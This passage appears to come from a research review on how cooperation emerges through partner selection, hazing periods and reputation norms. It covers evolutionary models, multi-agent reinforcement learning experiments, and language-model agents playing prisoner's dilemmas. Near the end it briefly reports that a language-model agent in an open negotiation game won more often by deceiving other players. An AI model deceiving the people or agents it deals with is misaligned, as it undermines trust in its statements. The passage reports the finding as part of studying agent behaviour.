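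Economists call an opening stretch of mutual defection a hazing period. It can support cooperation because an agent that cheats and loses its partner has to go through it again. With these payoffs, cheating a cooperative partner gains 2 (5 instead of 3), and each round of hazing loses 2 (1 instead of 3). One round only cancels the gain, so patient agents need two rounds to make cheating unprofitable. In the donation game, one round of hazing is enough, just as one round of punishment is.

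Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, studied this logic in a population whose members follow fixed sequences of moves and start over whenever their moves differ. When future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, cooperation lasts only if the opening run of defections (the hazing) is longer than (T − R)/(R − P) rounds, where T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Evolving populations tended to settle on longer hazing than this minimum, which lowers their payoffs. Cooperation also cannot be sustained if the chance that a pair breaks up by accident exceeds (R − P)/(T − P) per round, which is one half with the payoffs used here.

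The learners in *Defection at First Sight* cooperated after a single round of hazing, whereas this theory requires two. The paper's explanation is that leaving a partner has larger consequences in a population than restarting with the same one, because the next partner may behave quite differently. When the researchers let agents learn a separate rule for the second round as well, most defected in both of the first two rounds, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. This added freedom made the agents less cooperative, partly because frequent switching made it harder to learn which strategies worked best in the long run.

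### When every replacement is alike

A cooperator that leaves a partner needs a better one to move to. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024), in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, studied this on a network of 1,000 agents, usually with about 30 neighbours each. Agents learned when to cut a link. After a cut, one of the two former neighbours, picked at random, received a link to another random agent. Agents did not learn how to play, but tended to copy the move of neighbours that earned more. The hardest game tested had the payoffs of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

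The outcome depended on how often agents could change their links relative to how often they could change their move. On a fixed network, defection took over. When agents could change links often enough, everyone cooperated and nearly everyone followed Out-for-Tat. Agents with more neighbours needed more chances to change links, because cooperators had more links to defectors to cut. Cooperation also did better when agents copied successful neighbours less eagerly. Defectors earn more until cooperators have had time to cut them off, so eager copying spreads defection early on.

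More than 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat early on, whether or not cooperation later prevailed. But where defection kept spreading, some switched to always staying. A lack of alternatives explains this better than loyalty, the paper's term for it. A defector earns 0 from a neighbour that defects and would probably earn 0 from the replacement too.

Cooperation can also fall when leaving is too easy. It fell again when agents had to follow Out-for-Tat and could change links very often. Agents had cut their links to defectors, which ended up in isolated pairs. Because no agent could cut its last link, each defector could only play with and copy its partner.

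Leaving also helps only if defectors are worse partners than cooperators. In an extreme version of the snowdrift game, a cooperator earned as much with a defector as with another cooperator, so agents had little reason to leave anyone. Cooperation levelled off at about 80%, compared with 100% in the stag hunt.

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives exactly how different the available partners must be for partner selection to produce cooperation among a simple kind of learner. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, whoever its partner is. It learns by policy gradient, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The agents do not choose when to leave, because the model imposes one of the four rules on them.

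Suppose an agent plays two rounds under Out-for-Tat in a population where half the others always cooperate and half always defect. If it cooperates in the first round, it has a 1/2 chance of meeting a cooperator and keeping that partner. Otherwise it draws a new partner, who is a cooperator with probability 1/2. Its chance of having a cooperative partner in the second round is therefore 3/4. If it defects in the first round, it always draws a new partner, so the chance is 1/2.

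Now suppose instead that every agent cooperates half the time. The partner in the second round then cooperates with probability 1/2 whatever the agent did in the first, so the agent gains nothing by cooperating. In general, cooperating in the first round raises the chance of meeting cooperation in the second by the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. This was 1/4 in the mixed population and is 0 in the uniform one. The agent loses c each time it cooperates, so over two rounds it learns to cooperate more only if

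b × variance > 2c.

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so b has to be more than eight times c. The paper's factor of four is too low to satisfy its own formula. A two-round donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 therefore fails the condition. Longer games relax the condition because an agent that keeps a cooperative partner benefits for longer.

Reverse Out-for-Tat, defined here as staying only if both defected, leads to the same condition. It keeps defectors together, so an agent that defects risks staying with another defector, while an agent that cooperates always gets a new partner. Under both rules, an agent's own behaviour affects how cooperative its next partner is likely to be. It has no such effect if agents always stay or always switch, and in either case the population ends up defecting. Staying together can support cooperation among tit-for-tat players, but agents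 in this model cannot respond to what a partner does.

The researchers tested the theory by simulating 1,000 agents, with b = 3 and c = 0.1. Under Out-for-Tat and its reverse, the population split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors. Under the other two rules, defection took over. The dilemma was mild, with a benefit 30 times as large as c, but the starting population was still slightly too uniform to satisfy the formula. Its variance of 0.05 gives 0.15 on the left side, compared with 0.2 on the right. Random differences in what agents experienced probably supplied the remaining variation. In another test, every agent began with a 50% chance of cooperating, and a cooperative cluster formed only if the learning rate was high enough for chance results to make the agents differ.

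### Choosing from a pool

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), agents chose their partners rather than leaving one and taking whoever came next. At the start of each round, every agent saw the others' last moves and chose one agent to play with, which could not refuse. Two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 1 each, while an agent that defected against a cooperator got 4 and the cooperator got 0. Each agent played one game with the partner it chose and another with every agent that chose it, so a cooperative record brought in more games.

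The agents were Q-learners with separate neural networks for picking partners and for playing. Over 14 runs, their populations passed through four phases.

| Episodes (approximate) | What agents learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,500 | To defect, before they could choose partners well | Mutual defection |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | To pick agents that had just cooperated and defect against them | More exploitation, less mutual defection |
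| 5,000 to 15,000 | To defect against partners that had just defected | Exploitation fell, and mutual cooperation overtook it at about 10,000 |
| After 15,000 | To keep playing tit-for-tat | Stable, mostly mutual cooperation |

With random matching, the agents learned to defect and never stopped.

In the second phase, defectors used partner choice to find victims, which made exploitation easier. Cooperators survived partly because others picked them so often. The payoffs probably helped too, since none was below 0. An exploited cooperator was no worse off than if nobody had picked it, and it gained 3 whenever another cooperator picked it. In the donation game, it would have lost 1 each time a defector picked it.

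By about episode 10,000, 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. Defectors still chose partners that looked cooperative, but more and more of these partners played tit-for-tat and defected in response to the defector's last move.

During the third phase, agents that always cooperated earned the most. A tit-for-tat player that had just punished a defector had a defection as its last move, and others couldn't see the reason for it, so they were less likely to pick that player in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoided this penalty while benefiting from the punishment, as second-order free riders do.

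When agents explored more often by trying random actions, the population moved through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. When agents rarely explored, the population never reached the cooperative phase, even with twice as many episodes.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, object that if only the last move is visible, a defector could cooperate once to attract a partner and then exploit it. Anastassacos and colleagues did not explore this possibility, but judging by their payoffs, it would work against partners that always cooperate. An agent that alternated between cooperating and defecting with such partners would get 3 and 4 in turn, an average of 3.5, compared with 3 for cooperating every time.

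An agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting gets 4 when it defects against a tit-for-tat partner, because the partner sees that its last move was cooperative and cooperates. In the next game it cooperates, but its partner has seen the defection and defects, so it gets 0 and averages only 2. Ignoring any effect on how often others pick it, alternating is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of its partners are unconditional cooperators. A one-move record can therefore deter such defectors, but only if enough agents use it to decide how to play as well as whom to pick.

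Being unable to refuse a partner is another weakness. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024), agents on a grid chose which of their four neighbours to play with, and a game took place only if both neighbours agreed. Agents learned to avoid defectors and formed clusters of cooperators, and they learned more efficiently with longer memories. However, the training signal also compared an agent's own payoffs with the average payoff that the other action had earned across the population, which is information that an independent learner lacks.

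### How much do agents need to know about each other?

Few real agents can see everyone's last move. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this information agents need in order to cooperate. It used the same payoffs and partner-selection method as Anastassacos and colleagues, with 30 agents in the main experiment.

At first, each agent remembered only the last move that every other agent had made against it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20% of games. It rose above 40% when both partners, not just the one that chose the other, used each game to improve their future choices, but direct experience alone was still not enough.

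They then added one observer to each game, a randomly chosen third agent that saw and remembered both moves. With this change, more than 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation.

One observer per game adds little information. Each agent picks a partner once per round, so there are as many games as agents, and each agent observes one game per round on average and records two moves. Outside its own games, it therefore sees each of the 29 other agents move only about once every 15 rounds. With 50 agents, the interval is about 25 rounds, and mutual cooperation fell to about 85%. Cooperation rose above 90% again with a second observer per game, which cuts the interval to about 12 rounds.

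The extra observations helped agents look beyond the few partners they already knew, raising the average number of different partners an agent picked per episode from 1.5 to 4.26. With direct experience alone, an agent suffered if one of its few partners started to defect. Tit-for-tat players also attracted more partners, and their success made defection less profitable. With more random exploration, more agents learned to cooperate unconditionally, but mutual cooperation stayed below 80% because the population was less able to resist defectors.

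More information about partners does not always increase cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) had 32 learning agents pick partners using records of the last one, five or ten moves. In half of the set-ups, agents could also see who their partner was. An agent that exploited a cooperator gained 0.3 and the cooperator lost 0.3, so cooperators could lose by being picked, unlike in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues.

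When agents could not see who their partner was, they ended up cooperating about equally often whether records showed one, five or ten moves. But cooperation took longer to spread with the longer records, peaking at around 100,000 rounds instead of 50,000. With only one move to go on, a defector could not tell an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat player that had cooperated. Over five or ten moves, the tit-for-tat player usually had some defections on its record and the unconditional cooperator had almost none. Defectors could then choose the unconditional cooperators, and cooperation spread only once most of these had learned to retaliate.

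Showing agents who their partner was reduced cooperation more. With a one-move record, less than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation. Son and colleagues attribute this to defectors having less to learn than cooperators. Few agents pick a defector, so it mostly plays with the partner it has chosen and only needs to learn how to exploit that one. Many agents pick a cooperator, including several defectors, and if the cooperator learns a separate response to each partner, it has to learn to retaliate against each defector. With records of five or ten moves, agents relied less on their partner's identity and more on its behaviour, and mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

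The observers succeeded even though their memories were also about particular individuals. They used the full set of records to learn whom to pick, but their decision to cooperate depended only on the last move they had recorded for the partner, so what they learned from one defector applied to all the others.

Son and colleagues also tested agents that could not choose their partners and instead played with random neighbours on a fixed network. Populations defected more when agents had many neighbours and when the average path between two agents was short. On most random networks with more than a fifth of all possible links, populations ended in complete mutual defection.

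An agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same one twice in a row, so it is less likely to benefit from having cooperated with a tit-for-tat player. Short paths between agents can also let defection spread across the population in fewer steps. Partner selection lets agents return to the same partners, which can restore some of the benefit of cooperating with reciprocators that is lost in a dense network.

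### What makes choice effective

An agent decides whether to cheat by comparing what it gains now with what it loses if its partner leaves or others stop picking it. In the donation game, going even one round without a cooperative partner loses the agent more than it gains by cheating, so cheating is worthwhile only if the agent can replace the partner almost immediately. A pool full of defectors, a hazing period and a shortage of games all make replacement slower or less rewarding.

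The same obstacles can hurt cooperators. A cooperator that leaves a defector must also search the pool and go through the hazing period. Victims may stay where they are if good partners are hard to find, as some agents on the network did when defection spread, but making good partners easier for everyone to find would also let defectors move from one to the next. Records help resolve this conflict by making the search easier for agents that have cooperated and harder for those that have not, although defectors that nobody will accept may then have little chance to reform.

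A useful record has to distinguish defectors from cooperators without also helping defectors find the easiest victims. It has to be recent enough to reflect how an agent behaves now, and agents have to be willing to act on it. Learning agents act on records when doing so has brought them higher rewards, but people may be less consistent.

*Picky Losers and Carefree Winners Prevail in Collective Risk Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people played a collective-risk dilemma with robots. In this game, a group succeeds only if enough members contribute, and otherwise all of them risk a loss. People preferred cooperative partners only if their group had lost the previous game, so after a win they could still choose a robot that had contributed little.

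In the evolutionary model that accompanied the experiment, being choosy only after a loss had an advantage over both accepting everyone and always insisting on cooperators, even though it lets a free rider go unnoticed whenever others contribute enough to make up for it. When success requires only a minimum number of contributors, a group that has just succeeded has less to gain by replacing a member. But in a donation game, a cooperator loses 1 to every defector it accepts, however well its other games are going.

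## When does reputation tell an agent whom to help?

An agent that cannot choose its partners and never meets the same one twice can still use records of past behaviour to help only those who have helped others. This is indirect reciprocity, in which the return for helping a stranger comes from somebody else who has heard about it. It works only if reputations are known often enough, and if an agent can refuse to help a defector without being mistaken for one.

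### How often must reputations be known?

Most models split the donation game into two roles. In each round, a random donor decides whether to give up c so that a random recipient gains b. Every agent has a good or bad reputation, and discriminators refuse to help recipients they know to be bad. Let k be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation.

Suppose a donor meets a good recipient and refuses to help. It saves c, but has a bad reputation until its next turn as donor. Because each agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient, it will on average be a recipient once before then. With probability k, the donor it meets will know about the refusal and withhold b. Refusing therefore saves c and loses kb on average, so the agent does better to help if

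k > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, k must exceed one third for an agent to lose more than it saves by refusing to help. If donors know half of all reputations, an agent that refuses saves 1 and loses 1.5. If they know only a fifth, it still saves 1 but loses only 0.6. If only a share s of donors discriminate by reputation, the loss falls to skb.

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) derived this condition and compared it to Hamilton's rule. The chance of knowing a reputation takes the place of relatedness.

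In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) calculated how much a good reputation is worth when everyone knows it and all donors discriminate by reputation. If each new act completely replaces the old reputation, a good reputation is worth exactly one extra b, the benefit of being helped once. It is worth more under rules that make a bad reputation hard to lose.

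The condition may be less strict if agents remember old reputations. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021), where reputations vary by degree, missing some information mainly affected how quickly the population settled down, probably because an observer who misses one act can still rely on an earlier one.

Nowak and Sigmund also simulated 100 agents, with b set to ten times c. An agent's score rose by one when it helped and fell by one when it refused, and all agents could see the scores. Each agent had 2.5 interactions per generation on average, so the same two agents almost never met twice. After 166 generations, every agent helped recipients with a score of zero or more and refused the rest. When offspring occasionally received a random strategy, cooperation rose and fell in the same cycle as in direct reciprocity.

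### Which refusals should count against an agent?

A social norm is the rule by which observers judge an act and update the actor's reputation. The norm in that simulation, image scoring, bases reputation only on whether the donor helped, so an agent that refuses a defector damages its own reputation. With b = 3 and every reputation known, refusing saves the agent 1 but loses it 3, so it does better by helping the defector. Image scoring thus encourages second-order free-riding, since agents gain by leaving others to refuse defectors.

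Other norms also consider whom the donor refused. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, compare four.

| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

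To see how these norms differ, suppose agents A, B and C all start with good reputations. A refuses to help B, which gives A a bad reputation under every norm. B then meets A as the donor and decides whether to help. Finally, C meets B and helps only if B's reputation is good.

| Norm | If B refuses A | If B helps A |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | B becomes bad. C refuses B and becomes bad. | B stays good. C helps B and stays good. |
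| Simple standing | B stays good. C helps B and stays good. | B stays good. C helps B and stays good. |
| Stern judging | B stays good. C helps B and stays good. | B becomes bad. C refuses B and stays good. |
| Shunning | B becomes bad. C refuses B and becomes bad. | B becomes bad. C refuses B and becomes bad. |

If A has defected, image scoring lets B keep a good reputation only by helping A, which rewards the defection. Simple standing lets B keep a good reputation whether it helps or refuses. Stern judging requires B to refuse, so it also gives unconditional cooperators a bad reputation when they help defectors. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that this norm emerged in an evolutionary model with selection at more than one level. They attribute its success to its simplicity, because it punishes every violation but forgives promptly.

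Mistakes make image scoring worse. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) explains that a discriminator that accidentally fails to help becomes bad, the next donor refuses it and becomes bad too, and so on. If 1% of attempts to help fail, the share of good agents shrinks by 1% each time everyone acts. If everyone starts out good, half the population is bad after about 70 turns each, and the share of good agents keeps falling. Under simple standing or stern judging, an agent is bad only if its own last attempt to help a good agent failed, so about 99% remain good.

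Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that can survive such mistakes. They let judgements depend on the donor's earlier reputation, the act and the recipient's reputation. Each of these has two possible values, so there are eight situations to judge and 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging them. A donor's action can depend on its own reputation and the recipient's, which gives four situations and 2⁴ = 16 ways of acting. Pairing each way of judging with each way of acting gives 4,096 combinations. Eight of these, now called the leading eight, keep nearly everyone cooperating and resist any rare alternative, as long as everyone agrees about reputations.

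Glynatsi and colleagues describe four principles that the leading eight share:

- Good agents help good agents and remain good.
- Anyone who refuses a good agent becomes bad.
- A good agent may refuse a bad one and remain good.
- A bad agent becomes good again by helping a good one.

These principles determine five of the eight judgements. The other three concern a good agent that helps a bad one, and a bad agent that helps or refuses another bad one. Each of these actions can be judged good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, under which a good agent gets a bad reputation for refusing to help a bad one. People's judgements largely fit the four principles, according to Glynatsi and colleagues, but the evidence is mixed on whether people excuse a justified refusal.

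Errors of judgement reduce the incentive to help but do not necessarily remove it. If observers assign the wrong label with probability μ, helping a good agent raises the chance of a good reputation from μ to 1 − μ. Under simple standing or stern judging, this increase is worth (1 − 2μ)b. With b = 3, an error rate of 10% reduces the value from 3 to 2.4, which is still well above c.

### When agents disagree about who is good

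The leading eight were derived for public reputations, as if a central authority recorded everyone's behaviour and announced the result. If agents judge for themselves, one may consider a refusal to help justified while another considers it a defection. A single disagreement can lead to more, because it affects how agents judge later acts (*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, 2021).

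Suppose two observers disagree about whether a recipient is good, and a donor with a good reputation helps that recipient. Under stern judging, the observer who thinks the recipient is good approves of the donor, but the other now thinks the donor is bad, so they disagree about two agents instead of one. Under simple standing, helping anyone is good, so both observers approve of the donor.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculated the consequences for all the leading eight, which they number L1 to L8. Simple standing is L3 and stern judging is L6. Every observer saw every act, but each made its own mistakes.

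| Norms | A good agent that helps a bad one becomes | A bad agent that helps a bad one becomes | Cooperation when judgement errors are rare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3, L4, L7 | Good | Good or bad | Almost complete | Unconditional cooperators invade if b/c is above about 2 |
| L2, L5 | Bad | Good | About 80% | Less cooperation, but more resistant to unconditional cooperators |
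| L6, L8 | Bad | Bad | 50% or less | Defectors always invade L6, and invade L8 unless b/c is very high |

Stern judging fails because disagreements accumulate until about half the population considers each agent good. About as many observers then disapprove of helping as approve of it, so helping doesn't improve an agent's reputation.

The failure of simple standing is less obvious. According to Murase and Hilbe's approximation, when errors are rare, half of an agent's bad opinions are about agents whom almost everyone else considers good. An agent that refuses to help someone it thinks bad therefore has about a 1 in 2 chance of losing its own reputation. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent saves 1 by refusing but loses 1.5 on average, so it does better to help everyone. It should act on its own bad opinions only when b is less than twice c.

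Murase and Hilbe proved more generally that when opinions are statistically independent, as when only one random observer sees each act, an agent's best policy is either to help everyone or to help nobody. Suppose Alice must decide whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie will judge her by his own opinion of Bob, which she can't infer from hers, so she gains nothing by treating Bob differently from anyone else.

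Under simple standing, with judgement errors of 2%, the equations predict that 87.5% of opinions are good. Helping a random recipient is then worth about 2.5 to Alice in future help, whatever she thinks of the recipient, so she does best by always helping. Under stern judging, helping a random recipient brings her no future help, so her best strategy is never to help. No norm that relies on discriminators is evolutionarily stable in these conditions. The proof does not rule out a stable mixture of several strategies, and in earlier models simple standing and unconditional cooperation could coexist when the only other strategy was unconditional defection.

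Agents can reduce disagreement by watching the same events or by gossiping. In one model that Murase and Hilbe analyse, gossip means that one agent copies another's opinion of a third. With b = 3, c = 1 and 2% errors, stern judging is stable under their conditions when an agent that considers somebody good has at least a 67% chance that another agent agrees. At that threshold, about 60% of all opinions are good, so agreement has to be only slightly better than chance. However, agents also help each other only about 60% of the time. More gossip makes stern judging both more stable and more cooperative.

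Under some norms, agents agree about reputations even without gossip. When everyone sees every act and the error rate is 2%, if one agent thinks well of somebody, another agrees about 98% of the time under simple standing, but only 50% under stern judging. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, likewise found that some norms lead to high agreement among agents that judge privately. They add that agreement can lower reputations as well as raise them, since agents may agree that somebody is bad.

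*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) proposes scoring reputations by degree, so that one mistaken judgement need not change an agent's reputation from good to bad. Scoring by degree cannot fully replace agreement about reputations, because Murase and Hilbe's result for independent opinions also covers reputations with more than two grades.

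### Can learning agents make use of reputations?

These models test whether a norm survives once a population has adopted it, but learning agents also have to find the norm. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) identified two coordination problems for such agents. They must agree on how to respond to reputations and, if no authority assigns reputations, on how to judge each other.

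In the first experiments, ten Q-learners met at random and had to learn only how to respond to each partner. They played prisoner's dilemmas with c = 1 and various values of b. A central record used stern judging to label each agent 0 or 1, with one error in a thousand. Evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation under this norm when b is 5, but the learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a norm that labelled everyone bad. Even when b was 10, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

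Stern judging did not help because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If everyone defects regardless of labels, an agent with a good label gets no help, so no learner gains by being the first to earn one. Agents also behave erratically early in training, so labels barely predict how an agent will act next.

The labels also have no built-in meaning. Agents can help those labelled 1 and refuse those labelled 0, or do the reverse. If everyone adopts the reverse rule, stern judging labels everyone 0 and they all cooperate. Cooperation breaks down when some agents use one rule and some the other.

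As one of two remedies, Anastassacos and colleagues added fixed agents that always helped partners labelled 1 and refused those labelled 0. With b = 5, cooperation rose suddenly once these agents made up 20% of the population, and the learners adopted the same rule. The condition for indirect reciprocity may explain this threshold. If all the learners defect, only the fixed agents reward a good label, so a label that everyone can see is worth 5s, where s is the share of fixed agents. This exceeds c when s is above 20%. By the same reasoning, a game with b = 3 would need a third of the population to be fixed.

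The other remedy was an introspective reward, which mixed each agent's actual payoff with the payoff it would get by playing against itself. That second payoff is b − c for an agent that cooperates with itself and 0 for one that defects. The introspective reward raised cooperation to at most 75%. Almost 90% of the agents responded to labels, but some populations were split over which label meant "good". With introspection, fixed agents needed to make up only 5% of the population to bring cooperation to at least 90%, probably because the fixed agents only had to settle what the labels meant.

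In the harder version, a randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter by a norm it had learned itself. Judges received no reward for judging well, so an agent could benefit from an informative label only if others happened to provide one. Without help, the learners defected. With half the population fixed, they cooperated only 30% of the time. Also adding the introspective reward raised cooperation to 80%.

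These agents settled on image scoring in about three quarters of cases. Anastassacos and colleagues call the result a stable equilibrium, but under image scoring, a learner that refuses to help a defector still loses its good label. The fixed agents and the introspective reward may therefore have kept the norm stable.

### What if agents do not know which game they are playing?

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, tested similar remedies on agents that were unsure whether cooperation was worthwhile. Pairs of agents from a pool of ten played a public goods game in which each could contribute four coins and the multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 3.5. With a multiplier of 1.5, a contributor loses 1 and its partner gains 3, as in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Contributing is best for everyone at 3.5 and leaves the pair worse off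 at 0.5.

In the noisy condition, each agent saw the multiplier with a random error (standard deviation 2), so agents could barely tell one kind of game from another. Agents that learned with small neural networks cooperated at the following rates.

| Multiplier | Exact information | Noisy information | Noisy, with reputation | Noisy, with introspective reward | Noisy, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
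| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 31% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 45% | 49% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 78% | 83% |

Reputation recovered part of the cooperation lost to noise. It also appeared to raise cooperation where contributing was wasteful, though that increase did not pass the study's strict test of significance. Agents may have become more willing to contribute in general, without getting better at recognising when they should. Adding fixed agents increased cooperation further, and it reached 98% with a multiplier of 1.5 when fixed agents made up 90% of the pool. That average appears to include the fixed agents' own choices, so it is weak evidence of how the learners behaved.

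Simpler Q-learners with exact information achieved stable cooperation at a multiplier of 1.5 with reputation alone. This seems to contradict the failure that Anastassacos and colleagues found. Orzan and colleagues attribute the difference to a smaller gap between the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Another possible reason is that each pair stayed together for 200 rounds, so a partner's label reflected how it had just treated the agent itself. The learners could therefore have been using direct reciprocity.

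The norm was also a version of stern judging that used the true multiplier, which the agents were uncertain about, and left reputations unchanged when the multiplier was below 1. A real observer would often be as uncertain as the agents, and might condemn them for refusing to waste their coins.

### Caring about a good name

An agent may try to keep a good reputation even when nobody uses it to decide whom to help. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, studied this in Clean Up, a five-player version of the earlier game in which cleaning a river makes apples grow faster. They compared 120 trained agents with 120 people, both when players could tell each other apart and follow who cleaned and when players were largely anonymous.

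When they were identifiable, both agents and people cleaned more and collected more apples as a group. They also took turns cleaning instead of each keeping to their own stretch of river, and groups that took turns more tended to collect more apples.

However, the researchers built the concern for reputation into the reward, so the agents did not learn to value a reputation because it brought them help. An agent lost between 2.4 and 3.0 in reward for each unit its cleaning fell below the group average, but only 0.16 to 0.20 for each unit above it. The experiment shows how agents organise their work once they care about their reputation, but doesn't explain why they would come to care.

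The people had no such formula, so their results are better evidence that being identifiable promotes cooperation. But reputation may not account for the whole difference, because players could also fine each other, and a persistent free rider is easier to fine when everyone can recognise them.

### Reputation as a guide to learning

Two models from 2026 use reputation to change how an agent learns. In both, agents on a grid choose one action for all four neighbours, so they cannot help a good neighbour while refusing a bad one.

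In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reputation determines how often an agent tries a random action. Reputation scores run from 0 to 100, and an agent whose score matches its neighbours' average explores 2% of the time in the main simulations. At the strongest setting, an agent 50 points below the average explores about 12% of the time, and one 50 points above it explores about 0.3% of the time.

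This helps cooperation because a random action can lead a habitual defector to discover cooperation, but can only make a habitual cooperator defect. Cooperation also rose when low-scoring agents gained more points for cooperating and high-scoring agents lost more for defecting. The two changes together worked better than either alone.

In most of the simulations, agents also received a direct reward for their reputation. When this made up a moderate part of their total reward, about 60% cooperated, and cooperators with high reputation scores formed a checkerboard with low-scoring defectors. When agents cared only about reputation, almost all cooperated, because cooperating raised their scores. In the more informative test, agents received no reward for reputation, and cooperation still increased when low-scoring agents explored more and high-scoring agents explored less.

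In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reputation to set how much an agent's learning reward depends on its neighbours' payoffs. If the average reputation around the agent is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, its reward is 20% its own payoff and 80% its neighbours' average payoff. An agent in a reputable neighbourhood therefore learns to value what its cooperation does for others.

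With this rule, populations could reach full cooperation up to a temptation of 0.42, equivalent to a donation game with b about 3.4 times c. Above that, cooperation collapsed abruptly. The game with b = 3 and c = 1 has a temptation of 0.5, just past the limit. At 0.47, some populations with the same settings reached about 80% cooperation and others almost none, depending on whether clusters of cooperators survived the early spread of defection. Cooperation also required slow learning and a high weight on future rewards.

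Zhao and colleagues train agents on a reward that includes other agents' payoffs, though they present this as cooperation without direct incentives because the game's payoffs stay the same. In effect, reputation makes the agents partly altruistic, and they may cooperate without expecting anyone to return the favour.

### Who decides what counts as good?

Almost all of these results with learning agents depend on a rule that the experimenters chose. The exceptions are McKee and colleagues' human groups, whose members formed their own opinions, and the experiment in which Anastassacos and colleagues' agents judged each other. Those agents reached high cooperation only when the experimenters fixed half the population and altered the reward, so the experiment does not show that independent learners can develop a working reputation system by themselves.

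| Learning agents in | Who chose the rule for judging? | Could agents respond to a partner's reputation? | Did reputation enter the reward directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues, central record | Experimenters | Yes | No |
| Anastassacos and colleagues, agents as judges | Agents | Yes | No |
| McKee and colleagues | Experimenters | Not by choosing whom to benefit | Yes |
| Orzan and colleagues | Experimenters | Yes | No |
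| Li and colleagues | Experimenters | No | Yes, in most simulations |
| Zhao and colleagues | Experimenters | No | It set the weight on neighbours' payoffs |

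## Do language-model agents tell good partners from bad ones?

A language-model agent can read a partner's record in its prompt and reason about it in words, so it does not have to learn a reputation system by trial and error. Several recent models use this record well when they play the same partner for many rounds, but less well when partners keep changing. In a game with open negotiation, an agent won more often when it deceived the other players.

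### Why a high rate of cooperation is not enough

Models differ widely in how readily they cooperate. Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games in which the moves were labelled with arbitrary letters. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

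A model's developer predicted its rate better than its size or reasoning ability did, but the rate could change sharply between generations of the same developer's models. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

These cooperation rates don't show whether a model tells partners apart. An agent that cooperated at random 71.5% of the time would match Claude Opus 4.6's rate, but its responsiveness would be 0, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model does tell partners apart, its rate also depends on which partners it meets. Given how Claude Opus 4.6 responded to cooperation and defection, it would cooperate 71.5% of the time if its opponents cooperated in about three quarters of rounds, but only 49% of the time if they cooperated in half.

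Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other frontier models played only scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat, while the other 16 also played each other. This makes the ranking harder to interpret, because part of the gap between models may come from their opponents. The difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate, though, because it hardly ever cooperated even after its opponent had.

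Responsiveness, too, is an average over rounds, so it can hide changes at the end of a game. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost 100% of the time in the first round and still did so 57% of the time in the tenth.

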